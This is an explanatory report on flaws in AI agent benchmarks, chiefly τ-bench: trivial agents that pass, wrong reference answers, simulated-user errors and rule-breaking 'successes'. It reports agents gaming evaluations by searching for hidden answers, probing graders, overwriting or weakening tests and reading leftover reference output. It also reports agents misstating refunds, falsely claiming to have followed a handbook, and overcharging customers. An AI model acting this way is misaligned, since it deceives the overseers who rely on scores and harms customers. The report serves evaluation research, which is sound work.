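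### The do-nothing agent and the database dump

A do-nothing agent, which makes no changes to the database and returns empty replies, passes 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38 percent) and 7 of its 115 retail tasks (6 percent). An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent on the airline tasks.

All these passes come from tasks whose reference contains no writes and no required information. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is also 38 percent for any k. A language model's pass^k usually falls as k grows, so the do-nothing agent compares even better with language models on pass^k, the measure meant to reward dependability.

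Zhu and colleagues also tested a second trivial agent, which changes nothing either but outputs all the data. It passes 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the shop tasks. The airline figure has two parts:

- 38 percent are the tasks that the do-nothing agent already passes.
- 2 percent are tasks that leave the database unchanged but require a piece of text in the reply. The text is copied word for word from the database, so a full dump passes the substring check.

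Those 2 percent are one of the 50 airline tasks. In the shop, the dump gains about four tasks. It wouldn't help with amounts the agent has to calculate, such as the $41.64 that Mei Davis would save. A real agent also couldn't print everything, because it sees only the records its tools return, although one that reads out a customer's whole order might pass in the same way. Most of the problem in the airline tasks therefore comes from empty references, and very little from the substring check.

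Zhu and colleagues describe these results as overestimating performance by 38 and 40 percent. Those figures are the shares of tasks that a useless agent can pass, and a real agent may pass some of those tasks by doing them correctly. The GPT-4o agent scored lower than the do-nothing agent, so it must have failed some of the 19 refusal tasks. An agent can fail those only by changing the database, so they did detect forbidden changes.

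The do-nothing score still makes a leaderboard hard to read. *TAU-bench Airline*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University, lists 26 results between 10 and 56 percent. A score of 38 percent would beat 13 of them, including one of the two for GPT-5. (The models date from 2025, and HAL has paused adding new ones.)

### Why inactivity earns credit

When the target is the unchanged database, the grader can only test whether the agent changed anything. An agent that read the policy and refused passes, but so does one that crashed or kept asking questions until it reached the limit of 30 actions. A fault can even raise the score, because an agent that wrongly cancels tickets would pass the refusal tasks if a broken connection blocked every write.

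Agents with different weaknesses can therefore get the same total. Suppose one agent passes all 19 refusal tasks but only 5 of the other 31, while another passes 10 refusal tasks and 14 of the others. Both score 24 out of 50, or 48 percent, but the first needs to get better at completing tasks and the second at recognizing when to refuse. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show this difference without any new tests.

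Zhu and colleagues don't classify the flaw consistently. Their main text treats the do-nothing agent's success as a failure of task validity, but their detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts points under outcome validity. Both views are reasonable. If the task is only to leave the reservation alone, the agent deserves to pass, but the task is a poor test of ability and the designer should change it. If the task includes telling the customer why, the agent didn't complete it, and the designer should change the grader.

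### What would stop the do-nothing agent?

A grader can require an agent to explain why it stopped, as in Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain. One task asks the agent to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. The file's own data gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. An agent that stops without writing the briefing still fails if it gives no explanation.

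The drawback is that a program can no longer grade every task. Liu and colleagues use GPT-5.4 as a judge, and it alone decides whether the agent passes in the half of their tasks where the customer only asks for information. A lenient judge might also accept a stock reply such as "Our policy doesn't allow that", which a script could send to every customer.

The grader can instead require the agent to look up the relevant facts, as *From Evidence to Action* does. This needs no judge, but the designer has to account for every tool that reveals those facts. A program that looks up everything and then always refuses would still pass.

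AgentAbstain also scores refusals in pairs, which also keeps a program that always refuses from passing. For example, Emma Kim's reservation could be paired with an otherwise identical one booked this morning, which the agent should cancel. A program that always refuses would fail that second task.

Pairing doubles the number of runs, and each twin needs its own reference. It works only if the benchmark scores each pair as a unit. If the airline set had 19 twins added but every task were still scored separately, the do-nothing agent would pass 19 of 69 tasks, or 28 percent.

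A failed pair can also be ambiguous. An agent that correctly refuses in one task but can't operate the cancellation tool in the other fails the pair for a reason unrelated to judgment. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often agents correctly hold back in pairs where they completed the other task. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for excessive refusal, uses families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow and differ only in the facts that make the action authorized or forbidden. This helps to separate agents that can't do the work from those that misjudge whether they are allowed to do it.

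| Trivial agent on a refusal task | Database check alone | Explanation also required | Look-up also required | Scored in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tells everyone that policy forbids it | Passes | May pass | Fails | Fails |
| Looks everything up, then refuses | Passes | May pass | Passes | Fails |

The cheapest remedy is to publish the do-nothing score beside every result. Getting that score requires no calls to a language model, so it costs almost nothing. This doesn't repair the benchmark, but it lets readers see that 40 percent is barely above the do-nothing score on the airline tasks and far above it on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends reporting results from trivial agents, but nine of the ten benchmarks they examined had none.

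Some benchmarks have to be tested with a more capable trivial agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The software around the model retried failed requests, fetched successive pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had little left to do.

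The grader also checked the form of the submission instead of its contents. Zhang and colleagues made the models do the work themselves and compared the submitted records with the true ones. With both changes, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Either change alone failed to separate the models.

### When the answers leak

An agent can also pass if it has seen the answers. HAL used to list results on τ-bench's airline tasks for a few-shot agent, which receives worked examples along with its instructions. The file of examples included tasks from the test itself, and on December 8, 2025, the HAL team announced that it had removed these results. No check of the final database could have exposed the leak, because a refund copied from an example leaves the same record as one the agent worked out.

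Agents sometimes look for the answers instead of solving the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) used language models to help inspect the logs of their test runs and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

An agent can also pass by reading the reference answer or changing the tests. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, ran the reference program before the submitted one in the same process, so the submitted program could read the correct result from leftover memory. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and overwrite them without the password. Zhu and colleagues scored 100 percent by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

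The safest defense is to keep the reference out of the agent's environment. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Sierra that does this. A coding agent has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records and, in some tasks, from conversations with a simulated client. The benchmark then scores that customer-service agent on hidden tasks like those of τ-bench. Agents built by the best of six configurations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9 percent of these tasks, compared with 82.2 percent for agents built by an expert who had the ground truth.

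Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues audited all the coding agents' runs for attempts to get at the evaluation. They flagged three kinds:

- searching the files for hidden test data
- probing the grader, for example by reading its source code or guessing policy values through test tools
- looking for other hidden material, such as the simulated users' guidelines

In 17 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the coding software, the agent tried at least once to find the ground truth. None of these attempts succeeded, because the environment didn't contain it. The paper's term for them, "cheating-adjacent", seems fair, since coding agents normally explore the files around them and some of these searches may have been only that.

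Isolation doesn't stop a model from remembering answers it saw in training, and τ-bench's airline and shop have been public since 2024. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues therefore renamed both businesses and replaced every value in their policies, then adjusted the databases and references to match. An agent that recalls the old baggage fee will now get it wrong. The researchers left the telecom and banking values alone because they saw far less memorization there.

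A coding agent without access to the reference has to write its own tests, and these can be misleading. In one run, the product passed all ten of the agent's tests but only 59.7 percent of the hidden ones. In six other runs, the agent weakened a failing test instead of repairing the product. Weakening a test couldn't raise the official score, but it would have if the agent's own tests had been the ground truth.

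### Testing the grader itself

Trivial agents expose only some false passes. A designer can test a grader more directly by leaving out the agent and supplying end states whose correct verdict is already known. For Dana's kettle, a small set could look like this:

| End state | Correct verdict | Comparison of whole databases | Assertion that the kettle has a $36 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 refund to her card | Pass | Pass | Pass |
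| Incomplete: no refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong: $40 refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Over-broad: $36 refund, toaster order also cancelled | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Harmless variant: $36 refund, differently worded note | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Each check misgrades one of the five states. A designer can easily produce incomplete states by replaying the reference writes and stopping early. A task with five writes gives five incomplete states, counting the untouched database. A refusal task gives none because its reference has no writes to leave out, so the designer has to test the grader with whole episodes, including one with an empty conversation.

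Zhang and colleagues tested ComtradeBench's original grader by giving it flawed submissions. Invented records with a tidy report scored 0.987, the same as correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. Correct records lost 0.398 when the report contradicted them, so the grader penalized inconsistent reports but not false data.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark for graders. It covers 97 tasks on copies of four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the file store Box. Language models write programs that read the data before and after a run and decide whether the agent did the task. The benchmark then runs these programs on panels, which are sets of end states with known verdicts:

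- Natural endings are 556 states in which agents actually finished, 452 of them successes and 104 failures.
- Incomplete-state pairs combine a completed run with an earlier, unfinished state of the same work.
- Typed faults are successful states that the designers altered to break one known requirement.
- Legal alternatives are different results that the instruction also allows.

One comparison used 99 failed and 36 successful states from tasks involving collections of items. The model DeepSeek Flash either wrote a checking program once or judged each state separately by querying the service.

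| | Failed states passed | Successful states passed |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| Fresh judgment each time | 31.7% | 98.6% |

If an agent did 60 percent of such tasks correctly, and its failures were as subtle as these, it would score about 48 percent with the programs and 72 percent with the judge. On natural endings, the judge's average accuracy on successes and failures was 99.0 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for the programs. A designer who tested only on natural endings would therefore prefer the judge and would not learn that it misses almost a third of the subtle faults.

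Many of the programs' false failures look repairable. Ning and colleagues examined 149 of them and traced 109 to how a program handled identifiers or data formats. Only eight occurred because a program overlooked a legal alternative.

They also tested whether a checking program applies the instruction or only looks for a stored answer. For 48 tasks, they changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. One task was to reassign a garden plot and keep its status, which was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the new data. One program had "Active" stored as the right answer, so it rejected an agent that correctly left the plot dormant and passed one that changed it to active. Of 172 programs that had judged every state correctly on the original data, nine made a mistake on the new data.

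Even a perfect result on a panel doesn't rule out false passes. Another program that checked work on a collection of files judged all twelve states in its panels correctly. But it looked for certain records in the wrong part of one file and found only eight of the nine files the task covered. When Ning and colleagues replayed an old solution that left out the ninth file, the program accepted it. No state in the panels tested whether that file was included.

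It can be hard to judge whether a final state should pass when it contains more than the task asked for. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 195 states without seeing the reference verdicts. It could decide 192 of them and agreed with the reference on 191. In the remaining case, the task called for one label in the project tracker, and the final state had a second, unused label that also matched. The reference verdict was a failure, but Astra accepted the state.

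Errors on the panels predicted how the programs performed in use. Ning and colleagues let programs decide when an agent's work was finished, starting from two points in each of 44 runs. When the program had made no errors on its panel for the new data, the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of 33 runs. When the program had made at least one error, the agent did so in only 1 of 11. The analysis was exploratory and used only DeepSeek models.

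In one of these runs, the agent correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the work because it was checking for an older team. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the incorrect result. Asking the agent to keep checking its work, with no program to approve it, was more reliable. From the unfinished starting points, the agent then delivered correct work in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 33 with the programs. Across both starting points, the programs withheld work 17 times, and 13 of those times the work was correct.

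## How often is the reference itself wrong, and what happens when it is corrected?

Testing a grader on known end states works only if somebody knows the right verdicts. In τ-bench, people wrote the references by hand, and a mistake in one can fail every agent that does the task properly and pass an agent that makes the same mistake. In December 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon published an audit of all 165 airline and shop tasks, along with a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They estimate that faulty references limited scores to about 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the shop tasks. At those limits, an agent that follows the rules would fail roughly 15 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 115 shop tasks.

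### Four kinds of error in τ-bench

| Kind of error | What the benchmark contained | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reference breaks the policy | Shop: exchange an item for the identical item | The policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the product |
| One outcome where several are allowed | Shop: cancel an order as "no longer needed" | "Ordered by mistake" would be just as acceptable |
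| Wrong details | Airline: new bookings for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | The customer wants to book for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| Vague instruction | Shop: pay with "the credit card" | The customer has two cards, and only one matches the reference |

The exchange concerns the same order as Mei Davis's water bottle. The customer wants the cheapest available replacement, but the reference enters the old item number twice, exchanging the item for itself. An agent that does the same passes, while one that correctly switches to a cheaper version fails. Three of the 18 shop references that Cuadron and colleagues corrected had this fault.

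The shop stores the reason for a cancellation with the order, so two equally good cancellations with different reasons can leave the database in different states. The corrected reference accepts either reason. Some errors involve money, such as an airline reference that charges a passenger for two checked bags that should be free.

Vague instructions are the most common fault. Cuadron and colleagues found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions. An agent can still solve such a task when the simulated user chooses what the annotator had in mind. But if the user picks each of two cards half the time, a perfect agent succeeds in 50 percent of trials and has a 6 percent chance of passing all four trials (pass^4).

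At least seven of the 18 corrections to the shop tasks have no effect on the score, because τ-bench compares final databases. These corrections only remove look-ups or arithmetic, replace one look-up with another, or allow independent actions in a different order. For instance, one now lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence, but both sequences already passed. The number of corrected references is therefore larger than the number of tasks that marked correct agents as failing.

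### How the corrections changed the scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions of the benchmark. These are the scores without their SABER safeguard, which adds confirmations and reminders before writes:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
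| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 gains 33.6 points and moves from last place to first, while Qwen3-Thinking gains only 9.2. The three models' original scores were about equal. GPT-5 also did poorly on HAL's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, where the better of its two results is 48 percent, behind o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 percent.

GPT-5 may have lost the most because it followed the policy most closely, and so disagreed most often with references that violated it. The scores alone can't establish this, because Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote the instructions when they corrected the references, and the table shows only the combined effect. If about 15 airline tasks were out of reach, making them solvable could add at most 30 points. GPT-5 gained slightly more than that, so clearer instructions probably helped it on tasks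 it could already have passed.

The order of the models is less certain than the size of the gain. Each airline score averages three runs of 50 tasks, and random variation between runs gives it a standard error of up to 4 points. GPT-5's lead of 6.8 points over Claude Sonnet 4 on the corrected tasks is less than two standard errors of the difference. On the shop tasks, Claude moves ahead of GPT-5 by 0.9 points, or three attempts out of 345.

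The faulty references also affected the test of the safeguard. The safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. For the other two models the gain grew, from 14.0 to 19.7 points for Qwen3-Thinking and from 4.7 to 8.2 for Claude. Cuadron and colleagues write that the gains are consistently larger on the corrected benchmark, but GPT-5's was smaller. Its gain may have shrunk because asking the customer to confirm each write had already resolved some of the ambiguities that the new instructions removed.

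### Do other audits agree?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues audited the airline tasks separately in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), and learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two language models, which were not told the original verdict, then read the prompt, log, agent's submission and reference, and judged whether the run should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each question by hand.

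Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine references that were inconsistent with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight faults in the database or the grading. Cuadron and colleagues corrected 24 airline references, so both audits put the share of faulty tasks at about half. The audits differ more on vague instructions. Cuadron and colleagues counted every instruction with too little detail and found 31, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks where a fault had hidden an agent's ability and found eight.

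Excluding the 25 faulty tasks nearly doubled the average pass^5 of 13 models, from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. This is close to what arithmetic alone would produce. If the average over 50 tasks is 20.8 percent and the average over the remaining 25 is 40.0 percent, the excluded tasks must average

2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6 percent.

Removing half of a benchmark's tasks nearly doubles the score if hardly any agent passes those tasks reliably, whether they are broken or just difficult. The evidence that they were broken comes from the manual check, so how far the new score can be trusted depends on how good that check was.

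Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) also separates the airline tasks into good and bad ones, but it isn't a third independent audit. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the 24 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had found faulty and kept the other 26. HAL's description of the faults adds some detail, including expected values of the wrong data type and requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

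Among the 13 agents in HAL's table for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the best accuracy is 58.8 percent and the average is 44 percent. In the table for the 26 good tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best is 83.1 percent and the average is 62 percent. If both tables cover the same agents, the agents passed about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks. Such passes may come from a lucky choice in an ambiguous task, or from an agent making the same mistake as the annotator. Unlike Cuadron and colleagues, HAL removes faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so the instructions in the remaining 26 are unchanged. But those 26 may also be easier, since complicated requests give annotators more chances to make mistakes.

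Rabanser and colleagues also looked at how faulty references affect other measures of reliability. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the reference is wrong, and the best calibration score in HAL's tables rises from 0.74 to 0.93 once the faulty tasks are gone. (A score of 1 means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.) Consistency doesn't improve in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues measure it for each task as

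(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that fails every time has p = 0 and a consistency of 1. An agent that is always right and always marked wrong therefore gets a perfect score for consistency.

Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, has accepted much of the criticism. In the notes in its tau2-bench repository, it lists more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench and credits the Amazon audit as their basis. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints, clarify instructions, and add missing fallbacks for when the simulated user's first choice is unavailable. Sierra also credits proposals from outside users, including several from Anthropic. Maintainers have good reason to defend their own references, so Sierra's decision to change so many supports the audits' main finding, though it doesn't mean that Sierra accepted every correction.

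### Which corrections are open to dispute?

An auditor can misread a policy as easily as an annotator can. One debatable correction cancels a ticket because the customer says the airline approved the cancellation by phone. In another, a customer wants to switch to flights from a different airport. The original reference changes the reservation, while the corrected one cancels it and makes a new booking. Cuadron and colleagues justify this on the grounds that cancelling and rebooking is "often safer", which sounds more like advice than a rule.

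Several other corrections remove a database write because the agent would be making it too early. In one task, a customer has two flights on the same day, and the original reference cancels one. The auditors removed the cancellation because the agent should first ask which flight to cancel. But reference actions in τ-bench define the final database, regardless of when the agent acts. Without the cancellation, the target is the unchanged database, so an agent that asks and then cancels the right flight would fail. The correction makes sense only if the new instruction also has the customer keep both flights. The same problem arises in a task where the auditors removed a cancellation and an upgrade because the customer should first hear how long the flights take.

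These changes also affect which tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing. According to the printed corrections, four airline tasks that had no writes in their reference answers now have some, and four others no longer have any. Unless those last four require information in the reply, an agent that does nothing would still pass about as many tasks as before.

One correction to the shop tasks seems to conflict with the shop's policy. When a customer wants to change both the items and the address of a pending order, the correction accepts either change first. But under the policy, as Barres and colleagues print it for τ²-bench, the agent can't modify an order again after changing its items. On that reading, only changing the address first is correct.

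A reference that lists acceptable outcomes can also omit some. In an airline task with three passengers, the corrected reference accepts a total of 0, 3, 6 or 9 free bags. An agent that books two bags would still fail, although the reasoning that allows those totals should also allow two.

These doubts concern a minority of the corrections. Others fix clear errors, since no reasonable reading of the policy supports exchanging an item for itself or booking a ticket for the wrong person. But a label such as "Verified" only means that somebody has rechecked the tasks, so the corrected references need the same scrutiny as the originals.

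### When the simulated user makes the target unreachable

An agent can fail even if the reference and the instruction are both correct, because the simulated user makes mistakes. To measure this, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. The annotators checked whether each user message followed the general guidelines and the task's instruction, whether the user operated its tools correctly, and whether the message was natural and consistent. They counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

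| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

(A caption in the paper says that there were no critical errors in telecom, but the table and the text both give 6 percent.)

In one shop conversation, the agent asks the customer to confirm a change to an order. The simulated user replies "Please proceed. Thank you!" and sends the stop signal in the same message. The episode ends before the agent can make the change, so the database never reaches the target state. The policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation, but an agent that broke this rule and made the change without asking would have passed.

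In one airline conversation, the user is instructed to ask for a human if the outbound flight is unavailable, but instead agrees to a search for other flights and ends the conversation. Failing to follow constraints like this one caused most of the critical errors in the airline conversations. The most common errors overall were milder, such as breaking turn-taking rules, and agents could usually recover from them.

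Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates in telecom to its design. The user has a simulated phone, so it can look up the signal strength instead of inventing it. In all eight telecom errors, the user announced the end of the conversation before the agent had transferred it to a human. With only 50 conversations per domain, the difference in critical errors, six against three, could easily be due to chance. The difference in total errors, 20 against eight, is more convincing.

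If critical errors affect 12 percent of shop conversations at random, even a perfect agent can reach a pass^4 of only about 60 percent (0.88⁴). In telecom, where the error rate is 6 percent, the limit would be about 78 percent.

A tester can discard conversations in which the simulated user made a mistake. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used language models to judge whether each conversation was valid. The user had to communicate all the information the task required, pursue its goal, and be natural, consistent and not repetitive. With an ordinary simulated user based on GPT-5.4 nano, 86 to 96 percent of first attempts at the shop tasks were valid, depending on the agent, and 92 to 100 percent at the airline tasks. They repeated each task, up to 15 times, until they had five valid conversations, and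 scored only those.

Discarding invalid conversations removes false failures but could also hide real ones. Suppose an agent never asks for a passenger's date of birth and books the ticket with an invented one. Because the user never gave the date, the conversation would count as invalid, and the score would not reflect the agent's mistake. Published results should therefore include the number of discarded conversations.

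Simulated users can also make a task too easy. Language models trained as assistants tend to be cooperative, while real customers may withhold details or make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues built StressSim, a simulator that searches for the most difficult user who still has the same goal. For each task, it tries tactics such as revealing information late or asking for corrections, and keeps those that lower the agent's success without making the conversation invalid.

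With these users, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate in the shop fell from 59 to 38 percent and its pass^4 from 32 to 10 percent. This is close to the worst case, because the simulator searches for each agent's weaknesses on each task. Still, the results suggest that scores with an ordinary simulated user may overstate how well an agent would do with some real customers, even if the simulated user's errors make the scores too low for others.

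Making a simulated user more difficult can introduce new errors. Sharma and colleagues also tested simulators with tactics that other researchers had written by hand. When an emotional simulated user talked to an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano in the shop, only 46 percent of first attempts were valid, compared with 86 percent for the ordinary user. Without a validity check, many of the extra failures would have looked like the agent's fault.

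### Faulty references outside customer service

Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, had the same problem as τ-bench. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and most of the representative combinations of agent and model then scored higher. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 percent.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a database query, have even higher error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found annotation errors in more than half of the examples it examined from each of BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. After the researchers corrected part of BIRD's development set and retested 16 systems, some moved up or down the ranking by as many as nine places. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for building data pipelines,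 found benchmark faults, such as wrong references or overly rigid grading, in most of the failed data-transformation tasks it examined.

These error rates don't measure false failures directly, because a faulty example may still produce the right verdict on most answers, and auditors differ in what they count as an error. The changes in ranking are more informative, because a fault that lowered every system's score equally would not change the order.

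### How auditors find false failures

The simplest check is an oracle solver, a program that runs the reference solution and confirms that it passes. It misses mistakes that the tools allow, such as a reference solution sending an airline customer an unauthorized $150 certificate.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with emotional simulated users in ten service domains, shows how much such a check can miss. Its designers replayed the reference actions for every task and asked a language model to judge any inconclusive results. They then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found that 101 (17 percent) needed correction. They also had a person use the agent's tools to attempt selected tasks that every model had failed in every run. The person completed them, which is good evidence that those tasks were difficult but possible.

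Tasks that every model fails are a good place to start an audit, because there are few of them and a broken reference produces this pattern. Kirgis and colleagues also search for tasks that better models fail more often than weaker ones, which is useful because it can find a reference that breaks the policy even when weaker models pass by breaking it in the same way. Neither pattern proves that a task is faulty, so someone still has to read the policy and the runs.

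Reviewers who read through runs can also miss faults. Barres and colleagues reviewed simulated conversations for τ²-bench, looking for instructions that were too vague, too restrictive or open to several solutions. Reviewers could correct one-off mistakes by the agent or the user, so that a single bad message didn't end the run before they had seen the whole task. Barres and colleagues described the resulting airline and shop domains as verified, but six months later Cuadron and colleagues reported that both domains still had the faults they had found in τ-bench.

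A second auditor can expose mistakes and doubtful readings, provided that the two work independently. Their agreement should be measured against what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of tasks on which the auditors agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. The two airline audits flagged 24 and 25 of the 50 tasks. If the auditors had chosen those tasks at random, they would have shared about 12, agreed on half of all tasks, and had a kappa of 0. If they had shared 20, they would have agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and kappa would be (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. The similar totals therefore say little about agreement without a comparison of the two lists. Kirgis and colleagues do report that many of the issues were the same.

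Most of these methods start from failed runs, so the resulting corrections mostly raise scores. Auditors who also read a sample of passed runs can find some that should have failed, such as one where the agent passed because it sent the $150 certificate.

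## What does a correct end state leave unseen?

Even when the reference is right, an agent can pass by reaching the correct end state through improper means. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced τ-bench, writing that a full reward "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success, since an agent might issue the right return without the confirmation that the policy requires. (The audits of the references show that a full reward isn't always necessary either.) They kept the database comparison because it is fast and objective, and because the tasks were hard enough for 2024 models without further checks. GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of the shop tasks at the time. Newer models pass many more, so it matters more how many of those passes were achieved through improper means.

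### What the database doesn't record

The shop owes Dana $36 for her kettle. In each of these runs, the database ends up in the correct state:

- Missing consent: the agent makes the refund without describing it and waiting for a yes.
- Skipped identity check: the agent never confirms that the caller, who knows the order number, is Dana.
- False statement: the agent refunds $36 but tells Dana that she will get $40.
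- Harm later undone: the agent cancels her toaster order by mistake and then reinstates it.
- Luck: the agent never looks up the delivery date, which happens to fall within the 30 days.

A run that reaches the target state while breaking the policy, misinforming the user or ignoring the user's wishes is a corrupt success.

Lucky runs seem to be common. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) proposed a test for skipped look-ups. *PolicyGuide* (2026) presents a method for steering agents through a policy's steps. It applied a version of the test to the passing runs of an agent without this method. In the airline domain, 25.4 percent of the agent's writes lacked an earlier look-up that the policy requires, compared with 47.6 percent in the shop domain. With the steering method, the shares fell to 15.6 and 34.7 percent. The test uses a fixed list of required look-ups, so it may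 count a look-up as skipped when the agent learned the same fact in another way.

Failed attempts also leave no trace in the database. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a safeguard in which a second language model reviews each write before the agent makes it. In one airline task, the agent claimed that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The reviewing model accepted this claim and approved the payment, but the airline's tool rejected it because the card's balance was too low. The database did not change, and the task passed in all four trials.

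A grader needs the record of messages and tool calls to check whether an agent followed the rules, because asking the agent wouldn't help much. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under a long company handbook, reports that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. The agent often cited the sections it had broken.

### Corrupt success on τ-bench

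Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel technology company Amadeus, used that record in *Beyond Task Completion* to measure how many of τ-bench's reported successes are corrupt. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, also measures speed, cost and the burden on the user, but the verdict on a run depends on τ-bench's own result and six further checks. The first four checks concern procedural integrity, and the last two concern the interaction with the customer.

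| Check | What the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions obey the rules |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules is true |
| Execution consistency | The actions that the agent reports match its tool calls |
| Data faithfulness | The prices, dates and other facts it reports match the tool results |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated preferences |
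| Question fulfillment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why it can't |

Each check gives 1 or 0. If U is τ-bench's verdict and I stands for the checks in the order of the table, the stricter verdict is

U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf.

A single violation turns a pass into a failure. The formula can't do the reverse, so a correct run that failed because the reference was wrong still counts as a failure. Cao and colleagues also checked the agent's tone, its handling of personal data, and whether it referred to the right account. They left these checks out of the formula because every model scored perfectly on them.

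They ran three models four times on each airline and shop task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. GPT-5 then judged the runs using the policy, the task's ground truth and the full transcript, and had to name the turn in which any violation occurred.

| Model | Domain | Success rate | Success rate with checks | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
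| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were corrupt. In τ-bench's retail domain, Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points on the benchmark's own measure but trails it by 11 points once the checks are applied.

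The checks lower pass^4 more sharply because all four runs must be clean. If violations were spread randomly across GPT-5's successful shop runs, a task it passed four times would have about a 28 percent chance (0.73⁴) of staying clean, and GPT-5's pass^4 would fall from 0.58 to about 0.16. It fell only to 0.24, so the violations seem to cluster on certain tasks. Those tasks may make rule-breaking more likely, or the judge may misinterpret something about them.

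GPT-5 also had at least one clean success on 87 percent of the shop tasks, compared with 92 percent before the checks. It can therefore do most of these tasks properly, but not reliably. For Mistral, the same figure drops from 84 to 36 percent.

### What the agents did wrong

Some of the violations would have cost a customer money. In one airline task, the Mistral agent told the customer that an upgrade would cost $69 more. He agreed to pay that from his gift card, but the agent then made a change that charged the card $209. The run passed because the final reservation matched the reference.

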